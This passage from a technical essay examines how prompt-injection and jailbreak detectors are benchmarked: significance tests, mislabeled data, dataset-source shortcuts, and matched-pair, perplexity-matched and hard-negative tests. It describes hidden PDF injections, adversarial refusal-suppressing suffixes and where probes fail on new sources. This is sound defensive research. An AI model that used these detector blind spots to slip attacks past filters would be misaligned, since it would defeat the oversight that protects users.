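DeLong's test compares the AUROCs of two detectors. For each attack, it calculates the share of benign prompts that the attack outscores, and the average of these shares is the detector's AUROC. For each benign prompt, it calculates the share of attacks that outscore it. The comparison is based on how much each prompt's share changes from one detector to the other.

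For example, the detector in the first section's table of eight prompts had an AUROC of 0.875 because the benign question about phishing outscored two attacks. A second detector that gave the same scores, except 0.35 for the phishing question, would have an AUROC of 1.0. From the first detector to the second, the attacks' shares rise by 0, 0, 0.25 and 0.25, and the benign prompts' shares rise by 0.5 for the phishing question and 0 for the other three. The variance of these changes is 0.0208 for the attacks and 0.0625 for the benign prompts. Dividing each variance by the four prompts in its group and adding gives 0.0052 + 0.0156 = 0.0208, and the square root of that, 0.144, is the standard error. The gain of 0.125 is therefore 0.87 standard errors, for a p-value of about 0.39. Eight prompts are far too few for the bell-curve approximation behind that p-value, but the arithmetic is the same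 with a thousand.

How much it helps to test two detectors on the same prompts depends on how strongly the errors in their AUROC estimates are correlated. For example, two detectors might have AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.998, each measured on 500 attacks and 500 benign prompts, with standard errors of 0.0022 and 0.0014. If they were tested on separate prompts, the standard error of the difference would be 0.0027 and the p-value 0.26. If they were tested on the same prompts and the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the standard error would be 0.0014 and the p-value 0.03. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two published AUROCs alone.

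DeLong's test also works poorly when scores are near the maximum. If both detectors have an AUROC of exactly 1.000, the difference between them and its estimated variance are both zero, so the test statistic is undefined. If they score slightly lower, a handful of prompts determines the result, and the test's normal approximation becomes unreliable.

McNemar's test compares decisions at a threshold instead of rankings. It ignores every prompt that both detectors get right and every prompt that both get wrong, since those cannot favor either one. Suppose that on 1,000 prompts a simple detector makes 6 errors, a complex one makes 2, and they share one error. That leaves 5 prompts that only the simple detector gets wrong and 1 that only the complex detector gets wrong. If the detectors were equally good, each of these 6 prompts would be a fair coin toss. The probability of a split at least as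 lopsided as 5 to 1 is

2 × (1 + 6)/2⁶ = 14/64 ≈ 0.22

The complex detector made a third as many errors, but the evidence that it is better is weak. If the same pattern held over 2,000 prompts, with a split of 10 to 2, the p-value would be about 0.04.

Even a split of 5 to 0 has a p-value of 0.06, while a split of 6 to 0 has one of 0.03. So if the simple detector makes fewer than six errors on a benchmark, no competitor can be significantly better at the usual 5% level, even if it makes no errors. Researchers can check this before building a competitor by counting the simple detector's errors.

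### When the labels are wrong

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. Suppose instead that 10 of 1,000 prompts are mislabeled. One detector classifies all 1,000 prompts correctly. Another misclassifies 2 of the 990 correctly labeled prompts and matches the wrong label on 6 of the 10 mislabeled ones.

| | Detector that is always right | Detector that shares some labeling errors |
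|---|---|---|
| Errors counted on 990 correctly labeled prompts | 0 | 2 |
| Errors counted on 10 mislabeled prompts | 10 | 4 |
| Measured accuracy | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 99.2% |

The benchmark ranks the worse detector first. This can happen whenever there are about as many mislabeled prompts as errors the detectors still make, which is likely near the ceiling even if the labelers were careful.

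Label errors also limit AUROC, which is the share of pairs in which a detector ranks the prompt labeled as an attack above the one labeled benign. Suppose 5 of 500 prompts labeled as attacks are harmless, and 5 of 500 labeled benign are attacks. A detector that ranks every real attack above every harmless prompt will agree with the labels on all 245,025 pairs in which both labels are right and on none of the 25 pairs in which both are wrong. It will agree on about half of the 4,950 pairs with one wrong label, because both prompts are then really of the same kind. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.99. A detector that scores 0.997 on this benchmark may have learned patterns in the labelers' errors as well as how to recognize attacks. But labelers may err mostly on borderline prompts. A good detector could then exceed 0.99 without learning their errors, because it might rank a mild attack mislabeled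 as benign below the blatant ones.

Mislabeled prompts distort results much more when the limit on false alarms is strict. If 10 of the 500 "benign" prompts are really attacks, an FPR limit of 1% allows the detector to flag only 5 of the 500. The threshold must then rise to about the middle of the attack scores, so a perfect detector appears to catch only about half of the attacks.

A detector learns labeling errors in a benchmark most easily when its training data contains the same errors. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) describes a case from the detection of machine-written text. In one evaluation set from the DetectRL benchmark, 336 of the 1,008 records labeled as human were machine-written, as were 10,847 of 32,574 in the training set. A detector trained on this data scores higher on the evaluation set when it repeats the labeling error.

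*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) audited the labels in eight safety test sets. CourtGuard is a system in which language models argue over whether a response breaks a written policy. The researchers reviewed cases where it disagreed with the benchmark, and changed a label only if all three human auditors sided with CourtGuard. They changed 14.67% of the labels in their sample from BeaverTails and 14.44% in their sample from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

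Correcting the labels changed the order of the systems. With the original labels, a vote among several language models made the fewest errors on all 1,785 items, 256 compared with 258 for one version of CourtGuard. With the corrected labels, the vote made 192 errors and CourtGuard made 166.

That reversal is weaker evidence for CourtGuard than it looks, because the auditors reviewed only the labels that CourtGuard disputed. Each correction therefore turned one of its errors into a success, and nobody reviewed the labels that were wrong in its favor. Suleymanov and colleagues also say that many changes reflect different policies rather than mistakes by the original labelers. Many of the labels concern a model's response, so the percentages don't carry over directly to prompt benchmarks. But if even a tenth of that rate applied to a prompt benchmark, about 1.4% of its labels would be open to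 dispute, more than the 1% that a detector with 99% accuracy gets wrong.

Examples suggest that prompt collections have this problem too, but they don't show how common it is. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş found a harmful request labeled benign, so their detector was right to flag it, even though this counted as a false positive. They found two anomalies among only eight records. *JavelinGuard* (2025) criticizes WildGuardTest for labeling as a jailbreak a long prompt about translating a historical novel for a class assignment. But the prompt ends by telling the model to treat it as a default mode that overrides all previous requests, so a labeler could reasonably choose either label.

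Automatic labeling can mislabel every example of one type of attack. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) at first marked a tool's output as injected if it contained the attacker's text word for word. The software that simulated the tools broke up and reformatted multi-line text, so this method labeled every output with one particular attack as benign. Correct detections of that attack would then have counted as false alarms. The paper fixed this by running the same tool call with and without the injection and comparing the two outputs. In *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a language model rewrote each benign prompt up to three times, and every version inherited the original's label. The paper warns that some versions may have picked up wording that resembles an injection.

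Some of the errors that remain near the maximum score may be errors in the labels. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that 31% to 37% of the five most accurate models' errors on a deliberately difficult image recognition benchmark fall on images with wrong labels. That estimate depends on the AI judges that decided which labels were wrong. By contrast, *ATBench* (2026) reports that five reviewers checked every item in a safety benchmark for AI agents and changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on only 5 items. However, the reviewers belonged to the team that built the benchmark, and earlier filters had already removed doubtful items.

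Sometimes the labels are consistent but record something other than what their name suggests. Guo and colleagues tested their detector on a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user against the facts. When they gave the detector the true answer to each question, its AUROC rose from 0.540 to 0.941. The official label turned out to record whether the model's answer was correct, so this rise did not show that the detector had become better at detecting sycophancy. With a label that recorded whether the answer had moved toward the user's suggestion, giving the detector the true answers lowered its AUROC from 0.712 to 0.288.

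### What follows from a tie

The simple and the complex detector may differ in quality even if both score about 0.995 and no test finds a significant difference, because a benchmark can produce a tie just by being too easy. *SimGuide* (2026), a study of AI agents that plan around a user's preferences, has a clear example. It made the same five comparisons between ways of describing the user with each of three language models. All five differences were significant with the weakest model, three with the next, and two with the strongest, for which most of the scores being compared were already perfect. The ways of describing the user were the same throughout, but the benchmark detected fewer differences between them as the models got stronger.

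To show that two detectors are equal for practical purposes, a researcher has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and show that the data rule it out. In the McNemar example, the complex detector made 4 fewer errors per 1,000 prompts, with an approximate 95% interval from 1 more error to 9 fewer. This difference was not statistically significant, but if a difference of 5 errors per 1,000 would matter to the operator, the detectors have not been shown to be equal for practical purposes.

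A tie does not show that the complex detector is useless either, since it may be better on prompts outside the benchmark. Tied systems can also differ on prompts within it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) considers questions that the strongest language models all answer correctly. Comparing pairs of these correct answers still helped predict how capable 16 newer models were, though the advantage shrank when the researchers kept only questions that more models could solve. The method does not transfer directly to detectors, because they have no written answers to compare and a wider gap between scores can result merely from the scale used.

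When two detectors tie near the maximum score, a buyer can reasonably choose the simpler one unless supporters of the complex one prove that it is worth the extra money. The complex detector's higher cost is certain, while its benefit is only possible and has not been shown. The tie is less convincing as evidence that the complex detector has no benefit.

Suppose an operator initially thinks it equally likely that a complex detector is better than a simple one and that it isn't. If the complex detector is no better, the two will tie 95% of the time. On a difficult benchmark, a better detector might tie only 20% of the time, so a tie lowers the probability that the complex detector is better from 50% to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.95), or 17%. On a benchmark near its ceiling, a better detector might tie 90% of the time, so a tie lowers the probability only to 0.90/(0.90 + 0.95), or 49%. The complex detector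 already had the burden of proof because of its cost, and a tie near the ceiling barely changes that. If the complex detector is already running and someone proposes removing it to save money, the same tie is equally poor evidence that removing it is safe.

The burden should depend on how much the complex detector costs and how much harm a missed attack could do. A service might receive a million prompts a day, 100 of them attacks, and a complex detector might add a tenth of a cent per prompt, or $1,000 a day. If it catches one more attack in every hundred than a simple detector does, each additional catch costs $1,000. That is probably too much for an assistant that writes product descriptions and cheap for one that can move money between bank accounts. But a simple detector that missed none of 300 test attacks may still miss 1% of attacks, so the operator cannot tell from the test whether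 there is an extra attack to catch.

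## How the sources of a benchmark can reveal the label

Researchers usually take a benchmark's attacks from collections of jailbreaks or injections, and its benign prompts from somewhere else, such as an archive of emails or a set of instructions written for training chatbots. If every prompt from a source has the same label, a detector can get the label right just by recognizing the source.

Suppose a benchmark consists of 1,000 role-play jailbreaks and 1,000 ordinary office emails.

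| | Attack | Benign |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 1,000 | 0 |
| Email | 0 | 1,000 |

In a benchmark where all the harmless prompts are emails and none of the hostile ones are, a detector that flags hostile instructions and one that flags anything that isn't an email both get every prompt right. The second detector would wrongly flag a child's request for the model to play a friendly dragon and miss a hostile instruction planted in an email, but the benchmark contains neither kind of prompt. Keeping 20% of the prompts for testing doesn't expose the problem, because those prompts have the same gaps, and neither would adding 10,000 more from the same sources.

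A probe trained on this benchmark doesn't pick one rule. It gives weight to every difference between the classes, and more weight to the larger ones. Suppose the activations contain one direction for format and an independent one for hostility, each with bell-shaped variation and a standard deviation of 1. The two classes are 4 standard deviations apart in format and 1.5 apart in hostility. The best weights for telling them apart are proportional to those distances:

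score = 4 × format + 1.5 × hostility

| Test prompts | AUROC of this probe | AUROC of hostility alone |
|---|---|---|
| Same two sources | 0.999 | 0.856 |
| Attacks and benign prompts in the same format | 0.645 | 0.856 |
| Injections in emails, benign role-play | 0.011 | 0.856 |

In the second row, format no longer separates the classes, so its large weight only adds noise. In the third row, format points to the wrong class. These distances are invented, but they show how a shortcut can both inflate the probe's score and make the benchmark rank it well above a detector that would be more useful everywhere else.

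### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured this effect on his 18 datasets, which contain 105,034 prompts in total. He merged one tiny dataset into a larger one with the same system prompt, which left 17 for the main test. Six contain only attacks, five contain only benign prompts, and six contain both, though two of those six are more than 90% attacks. Someone who knew only each prompt's dataset could guess that dataset's more common label and be right about 90% of the time.

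Fomin's standard test was five-fold cross-validation. He shuffled the prompts, divided them into five parts, and tested each part with a probe trained on the other four, so every dataset appeared in both training and testing. For leave-one-dataset-out evaluation, he held out each dataset in turn and scored its prompts with a probe trained on the other sixteen, so no probe had trained on the source of the prompts it scored. He pooled the scores to calculate one AUROC, since a dataset that contains only attacks has no benign prompts to rank them against.

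| Model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The four models look identical under cross-validation but differ by up to nine points on the other test. The method comes from research on image and text classifiers that have to work in new settings. It has begun to spread in this field. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), for example, trains its probes the same way on 13 benchmarks.

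Official test sets have the same weakness as cross-validation. Six of the datasets have official test sets, and the Llama probe's AUROC on those was 0.997. The table compares the probe's accuracy on each test set with its accuracy when the whole dataset was left out of training. The two columns use different samples, so the smallest differences mean little.

| Dataset | Official test set | Whole dataset left out |
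|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (password extraction) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron (benign emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

An operator would struggle to predict which new sources a probe will detect poorly. The Llama probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but only 42.8% of HarmBench, although both are collections of harmful requests. It also caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

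Part of the fall in AUROC may come from pooling. If one of the 17 probes tends to give higher scores than another, a benign prompt scored by the first can outrank an attack scored by the second, even when each probe ranks its own prompts well. The best threshold for individual datasets ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, which suggests that such shifts are large. They are a problem for an operator who needs one threshold for all traffic, but they differ from a failure to recognize attacks. Pooling can't explain the whole fall, because AUROC also varied on mixed datasets taken one at a time, from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, where the attacks are instructions planted in emails, code and tables.

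In another respect, the average gap is too small, because datasets that stay near the ceiling on both tests pull it toward zero. If 40% of a benchmark's prompts had no gap and the other 60% had a gap of 20 points, the average would be 12. The Llama probe correctly passed 99.6% of Dolly and 98.0% of OpenOrca, two benign collections of instructions, even when the dataset being tested was left out of training. A similar dataset remained in the training data each time, and an audit by Fomin found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them benign. The five benign datasets make up 39% of Fomin's prompts. On the mixed datasets, he reports an average gap of 12.5 points without BIPIA and 41.1 with it, measured in accuracy instead of AUROC.

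Similar attack datasets can make the test easier in the same way. When Fomin left out all the harmful-request datasets together, the probe caught 44.6% of those requests, down from 71.1%. Leaving out all the jailbreaks or all the indirect injections made almost no further difference.

### Why the shortcut is hard to remove

To test how easily activations reveal a prompt's source, Fomin trained a classifier to identify the dataset it came from. The classifier's accuracy was 89.1% with activations from Llama's last layer and 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that represents activations as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Always guessing the largest dataset would give an accuracy of about 14%.

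That shows only that the shortcut is available to a probe. To find features whose weight depends on one source, Fomin compared the weight of each SAE feature j in a probe trained on everything, wⱼ, with its weight when dataset i was left out, wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾:

retentionⱼ = the smallest value of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

For example, a feature might have a weight of 2.0 in the full probe, and weights of 1.9, 1.8 and 0.2 when each of three datasets is left out in turn. Its retention is 0.2/2.0 = 0.1, so nearly all its weight depends on the third dataset. Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts (28%), and on Gemma the share was 44%. The Llama share depends heavily on the cutoff, ranging from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7. Six of the 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as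 on benign prompts, so comparing how often each feature is active in each class would not have singled them out.

Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is spurious. Mosscap accounts for six of the shortcut features, and every Mosscap prompt opens with the same system message about a secret password, which identifies the source. But Mosscap also supplies nearly all the attempts to extract a password, so a feature that recognized such attempts would lose nearly all its training examples when Mosscap was left out. Retention can't distinguish that feature from one that recognizes the system message. Setting all the shortcut features to zero changed the average AUROC on mixed datasets by only 0.1 points, because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that these features cause the gap.

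He also tried seven standard ways of making a classifier work on new sources. The changes are in percentage points of overall leave-one-dataset-out performance.

| Method | Change |
|---|---|
| Training against a second network that tries to name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/(dataset size) | −1.0 |
| Weighting prompts by 1/√(dataset size) | −0.5 |
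| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Setting shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

Fomin doesn't claim to have tuned these methods exhaustively. The second method is the most informative. Removing 16 random directions changed the result by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify datasets must also carry information about attacks. Removing these dataset directions raised accuracy by 21.4 points on the LLMail injections and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

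When source and label coincide completely, no statistical correction can separate them. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a language model was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive problem. Each type came from its own dataset. The probe was 100% accurate, and so was a probe that identified the dataset. After the researchers subtracted everything that source, number of answer options and response length could predict, accuracy fell to chance. They conclude that the probe had detected only format. But subtracting the source also subtracts the type of problem, because the two coincide, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the probe had detected reasoning.

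Changing the data works better, at least in a related task. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes meant to detect whether a model is taking a test or serving a real user. After the researchers rewrote real-use prompts in the format of a benchmark, an ordinary probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. Training on prompts in which format and purpose varied separately cut that rate to 7.2%. More data may also help. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), the gap between training prompts and unfamiliar kinds of injection narrowed as the training set grew.

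### What probes learn from one source per class

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, studied the simplest case, in which all the attacks come from one dataset and all the benign prompts from another. They trained a standard classifier, a support vector machine, on the activations of the prompt's last token. On new prompts from the same two sources, its accuracy was above 98% for every model and pair of datasets. They then trained it on Alpaca, a benign set of instructions, together with one of two malicious sets, and tested it on three datasets it had never seen. For Llama-3.1-8B the accuracies were:

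| Malicious training set | Same sources | Dolly (benign) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 86.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 94.2% | 7.5% | 15.2% |

Across seven models, the classifier caught between 0% and 30.5% of HarmBench requests, and larger models did no better. One likely reason is sentence form. Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of commands, while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, so a classifier that learned to treat questions as malicious and commands as benign would fail in this way. However, Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed threshold, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from a threshold that doesn't suit the new data.

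They next tried naive Bayes, which counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in each class. A word that is ten times as common in attacks multiplies the odds of an attack by ten. On new prompts from the same sources, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. They take this as a sign that the activation classifiers rely on surface patterns, but two detectors can reach 99% on an easy test in different ways.

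The experiment with cleaned datasets is more direct. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each malicious prompt but keep its structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers had correctly classified 98.6% to 100% of the original prompts, but they labeled only 8% to 37% of the harmless rewrites as benign. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless prompts in a different form, the classifiers labeled 82.7% to 100% of them as benign.

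These numbers show that sentence form strongly influenced the classifiers' decisions. Content may have mattered too, since the classifiers flagged nearly all the harmful prompts and somewhat fewer of the cleaned ones. The cleaned prompts are also written in odd English, unlike anything in the benign training data. A stronger test would add harmful prompts that GPT-4o had rephrased in the same way. If the classifiers didn't flag those either, form would explain almost all of their decisions.

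When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models themselves whether a prompt was safe, the models answered correctly for at least 96.5% of the prompts in each of four datasets. The information was therefore available, but the classifiers could separate their training classes without it, using an easier difference. The models were not tested on the cleaned prompts, though, so their high scores may also partly reflect easy datasets.

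### When a surface cue is good evidence

Some surface cues are part of the attack itself. An injection has to get the model to do something its user didn't ask for, so it normally contains an instruction, and someone who wants to know how to make botulinum toxin will probably name it. A detector that reacts to these features is using evidence, just as a spam filter does when it reacts to drug names. On this view, word counts succeed because attacks have a typical vocabulary, and operators should welcome a filter that takes little compute.

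The objection is sound for cues that attackers can't easily do without, and those cues should still work when the source changes. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) gives an example with injections that take effect only after a trigger. Its detector's benign training text came only from Enron emails, but AUROC stayed at 0.9996 or higher on other kinds of documents, cut to 100 words. The training attacks came from a fixed pool of components, so the result is better evidence about new documents than about new attackers.

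The objection is weaker for alarming words, because their value as evidence depends on how often they appear in benign prompts. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, and "kill" occurs in 20% of the attacks and 0.1% of the benign prompts. A prompt containing the word is then an attack 99.5% of the time. In a service for programmers, 2% of benign prompts might contain it, because programmers kill processes, and one prompt in a thousand might be an attack. If 20% of the attacks still contain the word, a prompt containing it is an attack only 1% of the time. The word is more common in attacks than in benign prompts in both settings, but a detector that learned its weight from the benchmark would raise about a hundred false alarms in the service for every attack it caught this way.

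Benchmarks probably exaggerate such cues. *Intent Laundering* (2026) finds that words with overtly negative connotations are unusually common in two safety datasets, which also contain more near-duplicates than a set of math problems. Wang and colleagues' classifiers flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest, which are harmless questions with alarming vocabulary.

But probes can learn more than vocabulary if the training data requires it. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, whose harmful and harmless prompts share alarming words, and tested them on types of prompt left out of training. Their AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than the best text-only classifier's. On 2,474 prompts from other collections, the advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts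 that sounded harmful. So the activations held information that word counts missed, but the probes' output still depended partly on how harmful a prompt sounded. The same may be true of injection detection. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the benign examples were the same conversations without the attack.

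### Two cheap checks

A researcher can check for these problems in an afternoon, before building a complex detector. One check is to train and test a text-only baseline, such as logistic regression on TF-IDF word counts, on the same prompts as the probe. This adapts an older test from language research, in which classifiers given only one sentence of a two-sentence problem did much better than chance. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a fake news dataset, argues that when such a restricted classifier succeeds, the benchmark needs more scrutiny than the model.

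If the word-count baseline scores nearly as well as the probe, the words with the largest weights help explain why. In *CrackedPDFs* (2026), a benchmark of injections hidden in PDF files, a TF-IDF classifier got a perfect score on new files, but its most important words included leftovers from how the researchers had generated the files. If the top words instead come from phrases that attackers need, the baseline may be worth using as a filter. A low baseline score doesn't show that the benchmark is free of shortcuts, since word counts can miss shortcuts in layout or word order.

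The other check is a dataset-identity classifier, which predicts each prompt's source from the probe's activations. The idea comes from image research. *Name that manufacturer* (2020) describes an early experiment in which a classifier identified which of 12 datasets a picture came from with 39% accuracy, compared with 8% by chance. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024), a modern network reached 84.7% accuracy on three large datasets that the researchers had expected to be less distinctive.

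High accuracy at identifying which dataset a prompt came from is common, and doesn't by itself show that a benchmark is flawed. If every dataset contained equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts, knowing the source wouldn't help predict the label. Researchers therefore also need to measure the accuracy of giving every prompt its dataset's more common label. When both accuracies are high, as they are in Fomin's benchmark, the usual test on new prompts from the same datasets can't rule out that a detector mainly recognizes sources. Researchers should then leave whole datasets out of training and test the detector on those.

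Some developers already run such checks routinely. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, evaluate their company's detector on 16 public benchmarks. Every release goes through leave-one-dataset-out evaluation and a test for whether its scores simply follow prompt length. They also train a classifier to distinguish training prompts from test prompts, and treat an AUROC near 0.5 as a pass. This last check can't replace a dataset-identity classifier, because a random split of the same sources will always pass it, however clearly each source reveals the label.

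## Building tests that can separate detectors

Leaving a whole dataset out of training shows how much a detector relied on familiar sources, but it doesn't change the prompts. If every benign prompt is easy to tell from an attack, simple detectors can still all score near the maximum. To spread the scores out, researchers have to change the prompts or what the detector has to predict. Each such change removes some easy cues but leaves others.

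### Matched pairs

A detector can't recognize an attack by its source if the benign example comes from the same document. *CrackedPDFs* applies this idea to injections hidden in PDF files, using 4,983 generated one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts, along with injected copies and benign look-alikes of them. A person can't see the injected instructions, which may be white, tiny or off the page, but a program that extracts the file's text still reads them. All versions of a document went into the same data split, so no detector was trained on one version and tested on another.

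Template, layout and subject no longer reveal the label, because both members of a pair share them. A natural measure is the share of pairs in which the injected file scores higher than its own look-alike. This is more lenient than AUROC, which also compares files from different documents. Two invented pairs show the difference:

| Document | Score of look-alike | Score of injected file |
|---|---|---|
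| Invoice | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Memo | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The injected file scores higher in both pairs, so the pair ranking is perfect. AUROC is only 3/4 because the injected invoice scores below the harmless memo, which also means that no threshold classifies all four files correctly.

The main detector in *CrackedPDFs*, which uses both the file's structure and its text, has the same weakness. The test set contains 973 pairs, each with an injected file and a benign look-alike, plus 973 other benign files. The detector ranked the injected file higher in every pair but classified only 95.9% of the 1,946 paired files correctly, which means about 80 errors. On the full test set, it missed 2 injections and raised 78 false alarms, so nearly all the false alarms must have been on look-alikes. Its false-positive rate was therefore about 8% on look-alikes and close to zero on the other benign files, and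 it would have seemed almost perfect in a test without look-alikes.

The main detector scored 0.960 on F1, the harmonic mean of the share of attacks caught and the share of flags that are correct. Other detectors did much worse. The best one that used only the file's structure scored 0.651, and PromptGuard, a text classifier from Meta, scored 0.390.

Pairing did not remove the leftovers that helped a word-count model get a perfect score. One was a fixed marker that the researchers had put around each hidden instruction to check that the insertion had worked. Only injected files contained the marker, so it still distinguished them from their look-alikes. Matched pairs remove cues that both members share, but not traces left by inserting an attack. The researchers deleted the markers from the text before training their main detector. A benchmark builder could also put the same marker around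 a harmless hidden sentence in each look-alike.

The perfect pair ranking did not carry over to every new kind of attack either. When the researchers trained the detector without attacks that spell out a message as an acrostic, it ranked only 42.4% of the acrostic pairs correctly, below the 50% expected by chance.

### Matching on a nuisance variable

When attacks are complete prompts, there may be no benign document to pair them with. Researchers can instead choose benign prompts that match the attacks' distribution of a nuisance variable, a property that separates the classes but isn't what the test is meant to measure.

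Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, matched benign prompts to attacks by perplexity. Each attack is a harmful request followed by a suffix that a search program chose to stop the model from refusing. Early programs produced gibberish, which is easy to detect by its perplexity, while some newer ones search for suffixes that read like ordinary text. The researchers sorted the attacks from three of the newer programs into 70 narrow ranges of perplexity, then drew benign prompts in the same proportions from a multilingual collection of questions and a collection of instructions. The benchmark contains 1,012 benign prompts and 1,012 attacks from five programs.

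Perplexity had an AUROC of between 0.46 and 0.51 on all six models tested, as the matching was designed to ensure. With that cue gone, the researchers could compare detectors that look for something unusual within the prompt. Windowed perplexity takes the highest average over a short run of tokens. Their own detector uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token. Let Z be the entropy at token t, measured in standard deviations above its typical value in the developer's instructions. The detector keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

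Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + Zₜ)

The prompt's score is the highest value W reaches. Suppose a benign prompt has Z values of 2, −1, −1.5, 0.5 and −1. W is then 2, 1, 0, 0.5 and 0, so the score is 2. An attack with Z values of −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.8 and 1.2 gives W values of 0, 0.5, 1.5, 2.3 and 3.5, so its score is 3.5. The attack scores higher because its entropy stays high, even though the benign prompt has the largest single Z value.

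| Model | Perplexity | Best windowed perplexity | Running total of entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.91 |

The test separates the detectors, and the better one depends on the model. Because scores were below the ceiling, Alshaalan and Rodrigues could also find out where the gain came from. On LLaMA-2-7B, a running total of how improbable each token was had an AUROC of 0.918, compared with 0.878 for a running total of entropy. Using the highest single-token value instead lowered these to 0.783 and 0.706, respectively. The running total therefore accounts for the improvement, and entropy was the weaker of the two signals.

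Matching removes differences only in the variable that the researcher matches. Here the attacks still contain harmful requests and the benign prompts don't. The procedure doesn't equalize length either, and a running total has more chances to reach a high value in a long prompt. On LLaMA-2-7B, the detector never raised an alarm before the suffix began, which suggests that it responds to the suffix. But the suffix comes last, so a score that grew with length would also tend to pass the threshold there. A test that also matched length would help distinguish between these two explanations.

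### Hard negatives

A hard negative is a benign prompt chosen because it resembles an attack. It can test a detector's reliance on several cues at once, including cues that nobody has measured. *PIDS-Bench* contains 1,472 hard negatives. The researchers found 872 by searching public collections of conversations and instructions for subjects such as security and system prompts. They wrote the other 600, which include explanations of attacks, technical documentation and harmless role-play. They trained three detectors on ordinary data and tested them at a threshold of 0.5.

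| Detector | AUROC, ordinary test | FPR, ordinary benign | FPR, public hard negatives | FPR, written hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.994 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.997 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.998 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |

DistilBERT and DeBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained as classifiers. The three models' AUROCs differ by only 0.004, but their false-positive rates on public hard negatives differ by about 15 percentage points. The word-count model does best on the prompts the researchers wrote, although it comes last on the ordinary test.

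Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. The researchers tested thresholds in small steps, and at none of them did any detector keep an F1 of at least 0.95 while flagging 10% or less of the public hard negatives. The lowest flagging rates the detectors reached at that F1 averaged between 22.6% and 27.7%. In one training run, DeBERTa scored 32.1% of all the hard negatives above 0.9, so these errors were not borderline cases.

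The word-count model's weights suggest that vocabulary is one reason. Words such as "disregard", "directives" and "hidden" raise its score, and words associated with overriding instructions occur in 22.7% of the public hard negatives. It gave a score of 0.85 to a user's request for help writing a system prompt that resists attempts to change a model's role. Sentence form also matters, since DeBERTa flagged 59.1% of the public hard negatives that contained explicit instructions, such as telling a model to play a character, and 24.7% of the rest.

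Hard negatives need careful labeling because they lie close to the boundary. In *PIDS-Bench*, two people separately checked 200 of them and agreed on whether the prompt was benign in 199 cases. They judged only a few not to be clearly benign, so labeling errors can't explain false-positive rates above 30%.

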